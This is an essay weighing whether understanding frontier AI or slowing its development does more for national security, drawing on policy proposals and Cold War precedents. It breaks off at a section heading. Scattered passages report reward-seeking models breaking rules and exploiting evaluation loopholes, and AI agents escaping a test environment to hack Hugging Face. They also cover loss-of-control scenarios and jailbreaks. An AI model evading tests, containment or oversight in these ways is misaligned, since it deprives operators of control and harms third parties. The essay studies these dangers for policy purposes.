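# Understanding AI or Slowing It: Which Does More for a Country's Security?

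## What do safety, understanding and slowdown mean for a country's security?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and producing images (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A few American companies build most of the leading models, and Chinese laboratories are their closest rivals. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and use models built in other countries.

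Governments treat frontier AI as a security matter because the same ability can be used for defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix them or help a hostile intelligence service exploit them. Much of the strategic writing is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many experts expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

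The United States is ahead of China in AI, so the argument is mostly about what it should do with its lead, meaning the number of months since it had the capability China has now. One side wants the country to focus on understanding frontier AI and influencing how people at home and abroad design, use and govern it. The other side thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and that slowing it down is therefore a security measure. Both sides say they want safety, but people use the word for at least three different things.

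### Safe countries, safe systems and slow development

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse) and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet "safety" and "security" apparently described the same work at this institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

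A country's safety is still different from AI safety. A safe country can protect its people, institutions and infrastructure from serious harm, whatever the cause. AI safety is narrower and means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. A country could run flawless AI systems and still lose a war to a neighbour with stronger ones. A country could also weaken itself by arming with unreliable AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warns that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, and that a defence ministry that adopts these models also takes on their vulnerabilities.

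Slowdown refers only to the pace of development, so a laboratory could delay a model for six months without testing it. Safety work can even speed up deployment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a mathematical model of a technology race in which investment in safety raises the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This is one theoretical result, but it is enough to show that making systems safer and slowing their development are separate policies.

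Deliberate slowdown covers any chosen reduction in the pace of frontier development, from a delay of a few weeks to a ban. Pacing is the form of slowdown in which development continues, but each advance in capability waits for progress in safeguards. American debate long blurred these distinctions. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recall in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that people used to see government testing of models as opposed to rapid development, with "doomers" asking for the tests and "accelerationists" resisting them.

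### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding AI" is just as hard to define. Broadly, it means reliable knowledge of what AI systems can do, why they do it, how they fail, and how to use or stop them. Different people hold different parts of that knowledge.

Scientists want to know how models work inside, but this is hard because nobody writes the rules that a model follows. Developers train large neural networks on more data than people could ever review, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the networks have learned. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for what it does, whatever its reasons, so very different goals could lie behind the same good behaviour. In a sign of some progress, Anthropic, an American AI company, has announced a method that translates a model's internal numerical operations into ordinary text, although Frazier and Rozenshtein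 note that it takes vast computing power.

A government has the more modest need to know what current models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute exists to give governments that knowledge. Access to the models is one obstacle, since companies do not always disclose what their internal models can do. Even an examiner with full access could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

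Developers also gain practical skill from building AI systems. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that algorithmic insights let a developer get more out of the same chips. This skill can be far ahead of scientific understanding. In Brundage's view, developers know how to build ever-smarter systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably.

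Soldiers, officials and the public need the more basic skill of knowing when to trust an AI system and when to overrule it. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders who don't recognize the limits of these systems will rely on them too much in a crisis, when errors do the most harm. A country can teach this skill through schools and training, even if it has no frontier laboratory. China, which also has AI laboratories, announced a nationwide AI education mandate in April 2026.

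A country may have a lot of one kind of understanding and little of another. For example, the United States could have the best engineers in the world while its government learns of a new capability from a company's announcement.

### How AI can harm a country

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, gave the US Senate a list of five problems that many later writers have drawn on. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes them as sudden "wonder weapons", slower shifts in the balance of power, non-experts with dangerous skills, AI systems that act on their own, and the instability of the race itself. The dangers to a country are sorted below by where the harm comes from, with one addition to Mitre's list.

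**Attack by a rival.** Mitre gives the example of a system so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks that its owner could disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats whether this is technically possible as deeply uncertain. James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that a defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering a weapon, and that an attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions.

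**Misuse by criminals or terrorists.** AI might guide a non-expert through making malware or a pathogen. Building such a weapon takes more than knowing how, as Mitre concedes, but related technologies are making the building easier too. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

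**Accident or loss of control at home.** An AI system may fail in a power grid or a hospital. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. Rendall and colleagues write that models seeking a reward already break the rules meant to constrain them. They cite an investigation by METR, a group that tests AI models, published in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

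**Dependence on foreign suppliers** is missing from Mitre's list, perhaps because he was speaking to the leading country's own legislature. The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few firms. Brundage names Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Even the leading country therefore relies on factories abroad, and some of the most important are in Taiwan, which China claims. A country without a frontier laboratory also has to rent its models, and the supplier or its government could cut off access.

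A country suffers **technological surprise** when it meets a capability that it did not know was possible or near. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top one per cent of human programmers. The surprise in this example comes from a domestic company, but it could as easily come from a rival's secret programme.

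The evidence for these dangers is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident records up to August 2026, finds strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. The evidence for catastrophic harm comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, with little from real-world experience. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave the country exposed.

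Progress on one security problem can also make another worse, warns Mitre, whose views NSI summarizes in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A government that rushes a system into service because it fears a rival's attack increases the risk of an accident, but delaying the system to avoid an accident may give the rival time.

### Pace and understanding are separate

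A country can develop AI quickly or slowly and understand it well or poorly, which gives four possible situations. People often talk as if it had to choose between speed and understanding.

| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | New models arrive every few months. Testers keep up, rivals can follow each other's progress, and armed forces learn the failure modes as they adopt the systems. | New models arrive before anyone has tested the last ones properly. Companies cut corners, and crises move faster than the people who must manage them. |
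| **Slow** | Developers hold each model back until they can test and explain it. The cost is later benefits and, if rivals do not wait, a smaller lead. | Years pass with half-finished systems that governments hide from one another. Nobody uses the time to study them, and each side guesses at what the other has. |

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, hopes for fast AI progress that is well understood and fears slow progress that is opaque. She argues that the long, opaque period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because states that cannot see each other's progress will misjudge it. Brundage fears fast progress without understanding. As evidence that companies already cut corners, he notes that outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He grants that better testing methods explain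 part of the change.

The two do not really contradict each other. Kreps assumes that governments and companies can see a fair amount of one another's work, for instance through published evaluations, and she puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expects AI to outdo people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. Seeing that a rival's model has passed a test does not explain why the model behaves as it does, so even the openness Kreps wants would not help answer that scientific question.

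### The security dilemma

States also face what political scientists call the security dilemma. No authority stands above them to enforce their agreements, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that in this setting a state that arms to protect itself often makes others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Some protection, such as bars on a window, worries only would-be attackers, but a navy can be used for attack as well as defence. Britain needed one to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened Germany whatever Britain intended. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, and would be much worse off if Russia alone did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good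 deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum's author favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

The dilemma is driven most by a state's fear that it will hold back while its rival does not. A state that could survive that mistake can wait and see. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* identifies two other conditions that help: defence has the advantage over attack, and states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Analysts disagree about whether AI favours the attacker. The postures are hard to tell apart with AI. States can count missile silos by satellite, but progress in AI is in code, data and private computing clusters, and the military and civilian versions are often the same product. States therefore fall back on rumour. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that a rival is close to AGI could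 unsettle the international order before any such system exists.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that military spending on AI is growing far too slowly to count as an arms race, and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma.

### The two claims

The strongest case for understanding is that a country cannot defend against a technology it does not understand. Knowing how AI works and fails lets a country use it widely, spot attacks early and influence the terms on which everyone else uses it. A slowdown binds only those who agree to it, and may cut a country off from the systems it needs to study. So, as Frazier and Rozenshtein argue, the country that best understands frontier AI will probably be best placed to deploy it at scale.

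The case for slowdown is that AI is gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, and a country cannot defend itself with systems it does not control. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that a general rush to deploy unsafe systems was a greater danger than falling behind, though it dismissed the fear of a robot uprising. The newer version of this argument takes loss of control seriously. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races may be overtaken by its rival, that the race could start a war, or that humanity could lose control of AI. On this view, time is a defensive resource, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for more of it when he called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier".

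## Why might understanding AI protect a country better than slowing it?

President Trump opposes slowing AI. On 21 September 2026 he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American victory, as The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports. People who argue for understanding AI usually share his aim of staying ahead of China, but they doubt that speed is enough. In May 2026, the American legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein argued on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, that the United States has to deploy the most capable models more widely than its adversaries do. They think it cannot do this without knowing how the models work and when they fail, so policymakers are wrong to treat understanding as something that slows development.

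They do not set the argument out step by step. Put together with the views of others on the same side, it runs roughly like this:

1. Rival countries will build powerful AI whatever this country does.
2. A country cannot defend itself against a technology that it does not understand.
3. Armed forces and companies will not rely on AI systems that they cannot trust.
4. Restraint at home does not remove threats from abroad.
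5. So understanding protects a country, and slowness does not.

### Do the premises hold?

Few people dispute the first premise outright. Even Bauschard (2026), who criticizes the race narrative in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a government that expects to lose its sovereignty if it comes second will keep racing even when it thinks catastrophe is likely. But rivals that keep building AI could still build it more slowly. The scholar writing in The Conversation contends that slowing AI in the United States would also slow it in China. This is plausible if followers learn from the leader, and The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes competitors replicating one another's advances. So the premise is probably right that rivals will build AI,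 but how fast they will build it is much less certain.

The second premise is too strong. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves mention that CISA, the federal agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks, has urged operators of essential services to plan for working offline. A hospital that can run on paper for a week has some protection against a cyberattack, even if nobody there knows how the attacker's AI works. But general defences like this are expensive, and a government has to know which attacks are likely before it can decide where to put them. Understanding also helps with dangers that no paper system would stop, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* points out that developers can currently find jailbreaks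 only by trying them. Interpretability, the study of why a model does what it does, might let them block whole classes of jailbreak. A safer version of the premise is that a country defends itself better and more cheaply against what it understands.

The third premise goes back at least to 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, warned that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. The Trump administration accepted much of this in its July 2025 strategy, listed in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It acknowledged that poor knowledge of how models work makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, told the Lawfare podcast that it will be very hard to reach the point where anyone could use an autonomous system with confidence.

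Yet the American armed forces are not waiting for that point. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. According to Air University, Hegseth also said he now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

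The premise therefore looks weak as a prediction about soldiers. It is more plausible for companies, which can usually wait. The Action Plan lists distrust and poor understanding, along with complicated regulation, among the reasons sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI. The premise is also reasonable advice for armed forces, which ought not to rely on systems they have no grounds to trust. In that case, though, part of the value of understanding AI is that it would make an army adopt it more slowly.

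The fourth premise is true but incomplete. A Chinese model does not become less dangerous because an American company delays its own, but foreign attackers also use American models. The Conversation cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described actors in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere using its model Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Google found similar misuse of its Gemini model. If an American company held back a more capable model, these actors would have to do without it until they could get something as good elsewhere. The premise also leaves out dangers that start at home, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

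Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The premises would show that slowing AI is not enough and that understanding it helps, but a country could do both. The argument rules out slowing down only if a slower country would understand AI less well, and people disagree about whether understanding depends more on access to the newest models or on time to study them.

### Frazier and Rozenshtein's programme

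Frazier and Rozenshtein ask the executive branch to take three steps it could take without new legislation. The first is to bring the leading laboratories together to share methods for reducing the cyber and biological risks of their models. The laboratories would also agree on conditions under which none of them would deploy a model with certain capabilities. Without such an agreement, a careful company may release a model before the public is ready for it because it expects a competitor to do so.

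Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down than to work together on understanding AI. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body for the leading laboratories, can lawfully host talks about testing methods, but its members might break the law if they jointly decided whether and how to release models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat an agreement among competitors purely to restrict output as illegal in itself, and that a safety motive is unlikely to make it lawful. A court would be more favorable to companies that fund safety research together while each keeps its own timetable.

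Frazier and Rozenshtein propose getting around this with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the president set up voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must first find that no option less harmful to competition would work. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the extent of this protection is uncertain because no court has published a decision on it. The guide lists two uses of section 708 in Trump's second term, one for munitions and one for nuclear fuel, but none for AI.

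The act also has a reputation problem. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that in February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was resisting the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A company that has faced such a threat may be reluctant to join a voluntary scheme under the same law.

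The second proposal is to rebuild CISA. The agency lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, to budget cuts, and those who remained then went on furlough during a 75-day shutdown of its parent department. The government plans to fill more than 300 posts, and Frazier and Rozenshtein want it to fill many more. CISA can also pay organisations to protect themselves when its director judges that a serious incident is likely, but Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that an agency so short of staff could distribute the money well. This may be the most useful of the three proposals, since knowledge of a software flaw protects a water company only if someone warns the company and helps it respond.

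Companies also need legal protection to pass on such warnings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend their liability protections to 2035. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026.

The third proposal is a quarterly survey of what each laboratory's best models can do, including models used only internally. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect such information from companies and keep it confidential. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used the act in January 2024 to make AI companies report their safety tests. Trump rescinded the order behind those reports when he took office. The government also routinely surveys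 industry. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing, Newsroom America reports.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened the case for this proposal. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment ran on an internal research model. A government that monitored only released models would have missed it. A quarterly survey could still be up to three months out of date, and it would depend on companies knowing what their own models can do.

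Three weeks after the article appeared, Trump signed an executive order that did some of what it had called for. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). It also gave the depleted CISA the added task of issuing binding directives to speed up cyber defence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A framework built around release may still miss models that a company keeps for itself.

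Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to fund basic research on how AI works. The National Security Commission on AI called for $32 billion for non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, and the government has spent about a tenth of that. The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data, supported more than 600 projects in a two-year pilot but meets only a fraction of the demand. Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to write the programme into law with a larger budget, bring more AI experts into government and give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre. Congress made a similar investment when the United States began to fall behind Japan in semiconductors, putting nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry.

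They also quote an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every public dollar that goes to the research resource. This figure exaggerates the problem because it compares all private investment in AI with one public programme. The shortfall against the commission's target is better evidence, although that target covered AI research in general, not only work on understanding AI.

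### AI literacy as a security asset

Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that a country gains more from a population that can use AI well than from a few months' lead on capability tests. Frazier appears to have written this article too, so it is not independent support for his view. But Kahl and Mitre reach a similar conclusion from a military perspective in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They write that American and Chinese models are only months apart, so victory will go to whoever can use the technology most effectively.

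If more people understood AI, armed forces and intelligence agencies could draw on a larger pool of recruits who already know what it is good for and when not to use it. The 2021 commission called the lack of such people one of the greatest barriers to getting the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ready for AI. Workers who can adapt to new tools would cope more easily if AI took over parts of their jobs, which could spare the country some political unrest. Citizens might also be harder to fool with fake audio and video.

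Efforts to train people to spot deceptive messages have had mixed results, as Just Security acknowledges. But Finland, without a frontier AI laboratory, teaches children from the early grades to recognise Russian misinformation, and the results look promising.

The article also treats public distrust as a weakness. It reports that only 17 per cent of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years, compared with as many as 83 per cent in China. It suggests public demonstrations in libraries, modelled on the events that introduced rural Americans to electric appliances in the 1930s. But optimism is a poor measure of how well people understand AI. Someone who learns how often a model makes things up may well trust it less, and would be right to. Education is also slow, so a reform that begins in primary schools will not help against a cyberattack next year.

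### Knowing about a danger does not remove it

Understanding AI may not be enough to control it, just as doctors understood many diseases long before they could cure them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute know as much about frontier AI as anyone, yet in the weeks before an event that LawAI co-hosted in August 2026, all four disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents.

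Defenders of understanding can reply that people who understand a danger at least know what to do about it. A developer that finds a software flaw, for example, can often fix it within days. This is a good reply when a remedy exists, but when there is none yet, people may only be able to wait. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing some of its training. Frazier and Rozenshtein's programme for understanding also includes some restraint, since they want laboratories to agree not to deploy certain models.

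### Understanding can leak to rivals

A country that publishes what it learns about AI also teaches its rivals, and researchers often need the same materials that rivals want. The Action Plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly because academics need access to a model's inner workings for rigorous experiments. Anyone in the world can download and modify these models, including Chinese laboratories. Knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it stronger. The Federation of American Scientists hopes that interpretability will lead to better-designed systems, and a rival could use the same insights to improve its own.

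The government could keep some of the knowledge secret by making the results of Frazier and Rozenshtein's survey confidential, and it can close meetings under section 708 to the public for reasons of national defence. But secrecy can also keep warnings from hospitals and allies that need them. Some leaks are welcome because safety knowledge can help both countries. Kahl and Mitre want Washington to share information about AI incidents and good safety practice with Beijing, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans too.

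Whether sharing knowledge about AI makes a country safer depends on what it shares. Everyone is safer if China knows how to stop its AI agents from escaping, but telling it how to train a model with half the chips gives away part of the country's lead. Many findings fall in between. A paper on a new jailbreak helps developers block it and attackers use it, and who gains more depends on who acts first.

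### Is understanding a pretext for racing?

Sceptics suspect that governments talk about understanding AI so that they can keep racing with a clear conscience, and they have some grounds for this. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* gives examples of politicians and lobbyists from both parties who invoke competition with China, often as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. The Action Plan calls for breakthroughs in interpretability but also for removing "red tape". Frazier and Rozenshtein's title includes the word "dominating".

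An argument can be convenient for someone and still be right, and there are ways to tell whether a government means it. A government that cares about understanding AI will fund the research and sometimes hold a system back because of what the research finds. The United States does poorly on funding, having spent little relative to the commission's target, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would not hold systems back either. Frazier and Rozenshtein do better than the government they advise, because they ask for both the funding and the agreements not to deploy.

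### Few people propose slowing down alone

The argument for understanding AI is strongest against a country stopping alone while its rivals continue, but hardly anyone prominent proposes this. Amodei's plan, for example, has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, such as requiring a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability to pass safety checks before further development. Finally, governments, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate worldwide, with inspections. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China.

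Amodei also needs the same legal help as Frazier and Rozenshtein. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he has asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories can discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Section 708 might provide one. The two plans differ mainly in what the companies would agree to limit. Frazier and Rozenshtein want limits on deployment, which would let a company keep improving a model internally. Amodei's limits could also cover training, including the computing power it uses and the use of AI to build better AI.

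Defenders of understanding can still reply that if every American laboratory slows down together, the United States has slowed down without China. Amodei's second step is therefore open to the objection in the first premise, that rivals will build the technology anyway. His plan meets that objection only at the third step, when China joins in.

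## What happened when countries led, followed or held back with earlier technologies?

Governments had to choose whether to race, follow or hold back on new technologies long before AI. Five earlier cases offer a rough test of the claim that understanding a technology protects a country and going slowly does not. They show where the claim is weak, but they cannot settle it, because there are only five and each country won or lost for many reasons.

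### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Almost everyone in Washington had expected it to last longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects forecasts from the time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, gave three different estimates of how long the Soviets would need, all within three months of 1945, and the last was 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

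American officials understood the bomb much better than they understood the Soviet Union. Groves knew more than anyone about making a bomb, but his guess was among the worst. One reason was that he knew, as few others did, that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The shortage did slow the Soviet project considerably, according to Gordin. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Groves had not accounted for Stalin's power to force a ruined economy to find it and build an entire nuclear industry. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's work in Soviet archives, cites a CIA estimate that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb by 1950.

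The Soviet Union also had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a sketch of the American bomb and explained implosion, the method of setting it off by squeezing the nuclear material with ordinary explosives. Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports an estimate that Fuchs alone saved six months to two years. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 Soviet test the direct result of espionage.

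The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project. In replies to readers of his blog post *Why spy?* (2015), he explains that Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and redid all the work themselves. Most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the nuclear material, and the Soviets had to work out most of that on their own. Even with the stolen designs, they needed four years from the start of their full-scale effort, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

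Stolen knowledge was also of little use until Soviet leaders believed it. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the country waste money. Stalin granted all of the bomb project's requests only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombings did more than the stolen secrets to make the Soviet Union hurry.

After the war, the United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. It had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin knew from Fuchs that the stockpile was small. He expected threats, so he took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that they would not work. Holloway concludes that the bomb helped to break up the wartime alliance. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence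 Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) credits the bomb with giving the United States "unparalleled international influence", but that is hard to reconcile with the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. The monopoly may still have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody can know whether one would have come without it.

The United States could have tried to exploit its nuclear monopoly by force but chose not to. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, draws the lesson that a large but indecisive lead in AI is worth little to a country that is unwilling to attack. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to win a race without saying what the winner would do next.

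Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs in advance, because their monopoly worried him. That supports the premise that rivals will build a powerful technology even if one country holds back. But catching up did not make the Soviet Union feel secure. Its test alarmed the Americans when the Soviets had hardly any bombs to deter them with.

### Sputnik and the fear of surprise

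On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US government had expected it, although Americans still remember it as the classic technological surprise. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the warnings through declassified documents. In December 1955 US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that it could happen that year, but the CIA did not know the exact date. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an obvious interest in its own reputation, but the documents support the account.

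President Eisenhower had also decided not to hurry, and the United States knowingly let the Soviet Union go first. In 1955 his administration chose a satellite project called Vanguard, which promised better scientific instruments but would not be ready before 1958. The Army had offered to launch about a year sooner with a rocket it already had. Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look peaceful and did not want it to expose military secrets or delay work on missiles. In September 1956 the Army launched a rocket that needed only a working fourth stage to put a small payload into orbit, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*.

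Launching a satellite second did the United States very little military harm. Photographs from American spy planes had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US Army put up its own satellite within four months. Sputnik also set a precedent Eisenhower had wanted, that a satellite could pass over any country without permission.

The political damage was much greater. Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but he kept the reasons for his confidence secret. Neither the press nor the public believed him, and the government's understanding did not protect it from a public panic. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, his greatest error was failing to see the psychological side of being first. His advisers had warned him about it. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, had written in 1955 that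 the prestige at stake made this a race the country must not lose.

Four months after Sputnik, on 7 February 1958, the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Its first tasks were space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. In a speech in Detroit a year later, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, described the wider aim as more basic research "to prevent Sputnik surprises in the future" (reproduced in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*).

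DARPA now describes preventing technological surprise as its original mission. Windham and Van Atta's *DARPA—The Innovation Icon* repeats that description but dates the role to the early 1960s, when the agency began small programmes in materials, computing and human behaviour. The computing programme led to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The agency funded many risky ideas so that the United States would be more likely to find out first what was possible, rather than trying to predict exactly what a rival would build.

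DARPA soon took on a second aim, to create surprises for America's enemies, which is a good example of the security dilemma. But some of its research made restraint easier. Van Atta explains in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that DARPA's VELA satellites could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. This gave the United States a way to check that others were keeping to the 1963 test ban treaty. Supporters of an AI agreement often look to nuclear arms control as a model.

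### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States had a large biological weapons programme from the Second World War until 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced it without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. The government destroyed its stocks and limited its research to defence. Nixon's written order, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, still allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where this was necessary to work out what defences the country needed.

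Nixon's advisers did not think they were giving up much. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and are hard to aim, and the United States could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes another motive. Biological weapons were cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. A leading country may therefore have a selfish reason to hold back if most of its discoveries would help others catch up.

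In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas trace to the 1920s in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many at institutes disguised as civilian. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

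American intelligence agencies suspected that the Soviets were cheating, but they had little idea of the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had also kept their programme going in secret.

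Of the five cases, biological weapons give the strongest support to people who fear that a rival will exploit restraint. The Soviet Union did so for two decades, and American research on defences could not reveal what was happening inside Soviet laboratories. Yet the United States came to no known harm. It saved money on weapons that it never needed, and its nuclear forces still deterred an attack. It was probably also partly lucky, since Alibek described plans to load smallpox and plague into missiles, and no vaccine programme of the time could have protected every American city.

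### The tank

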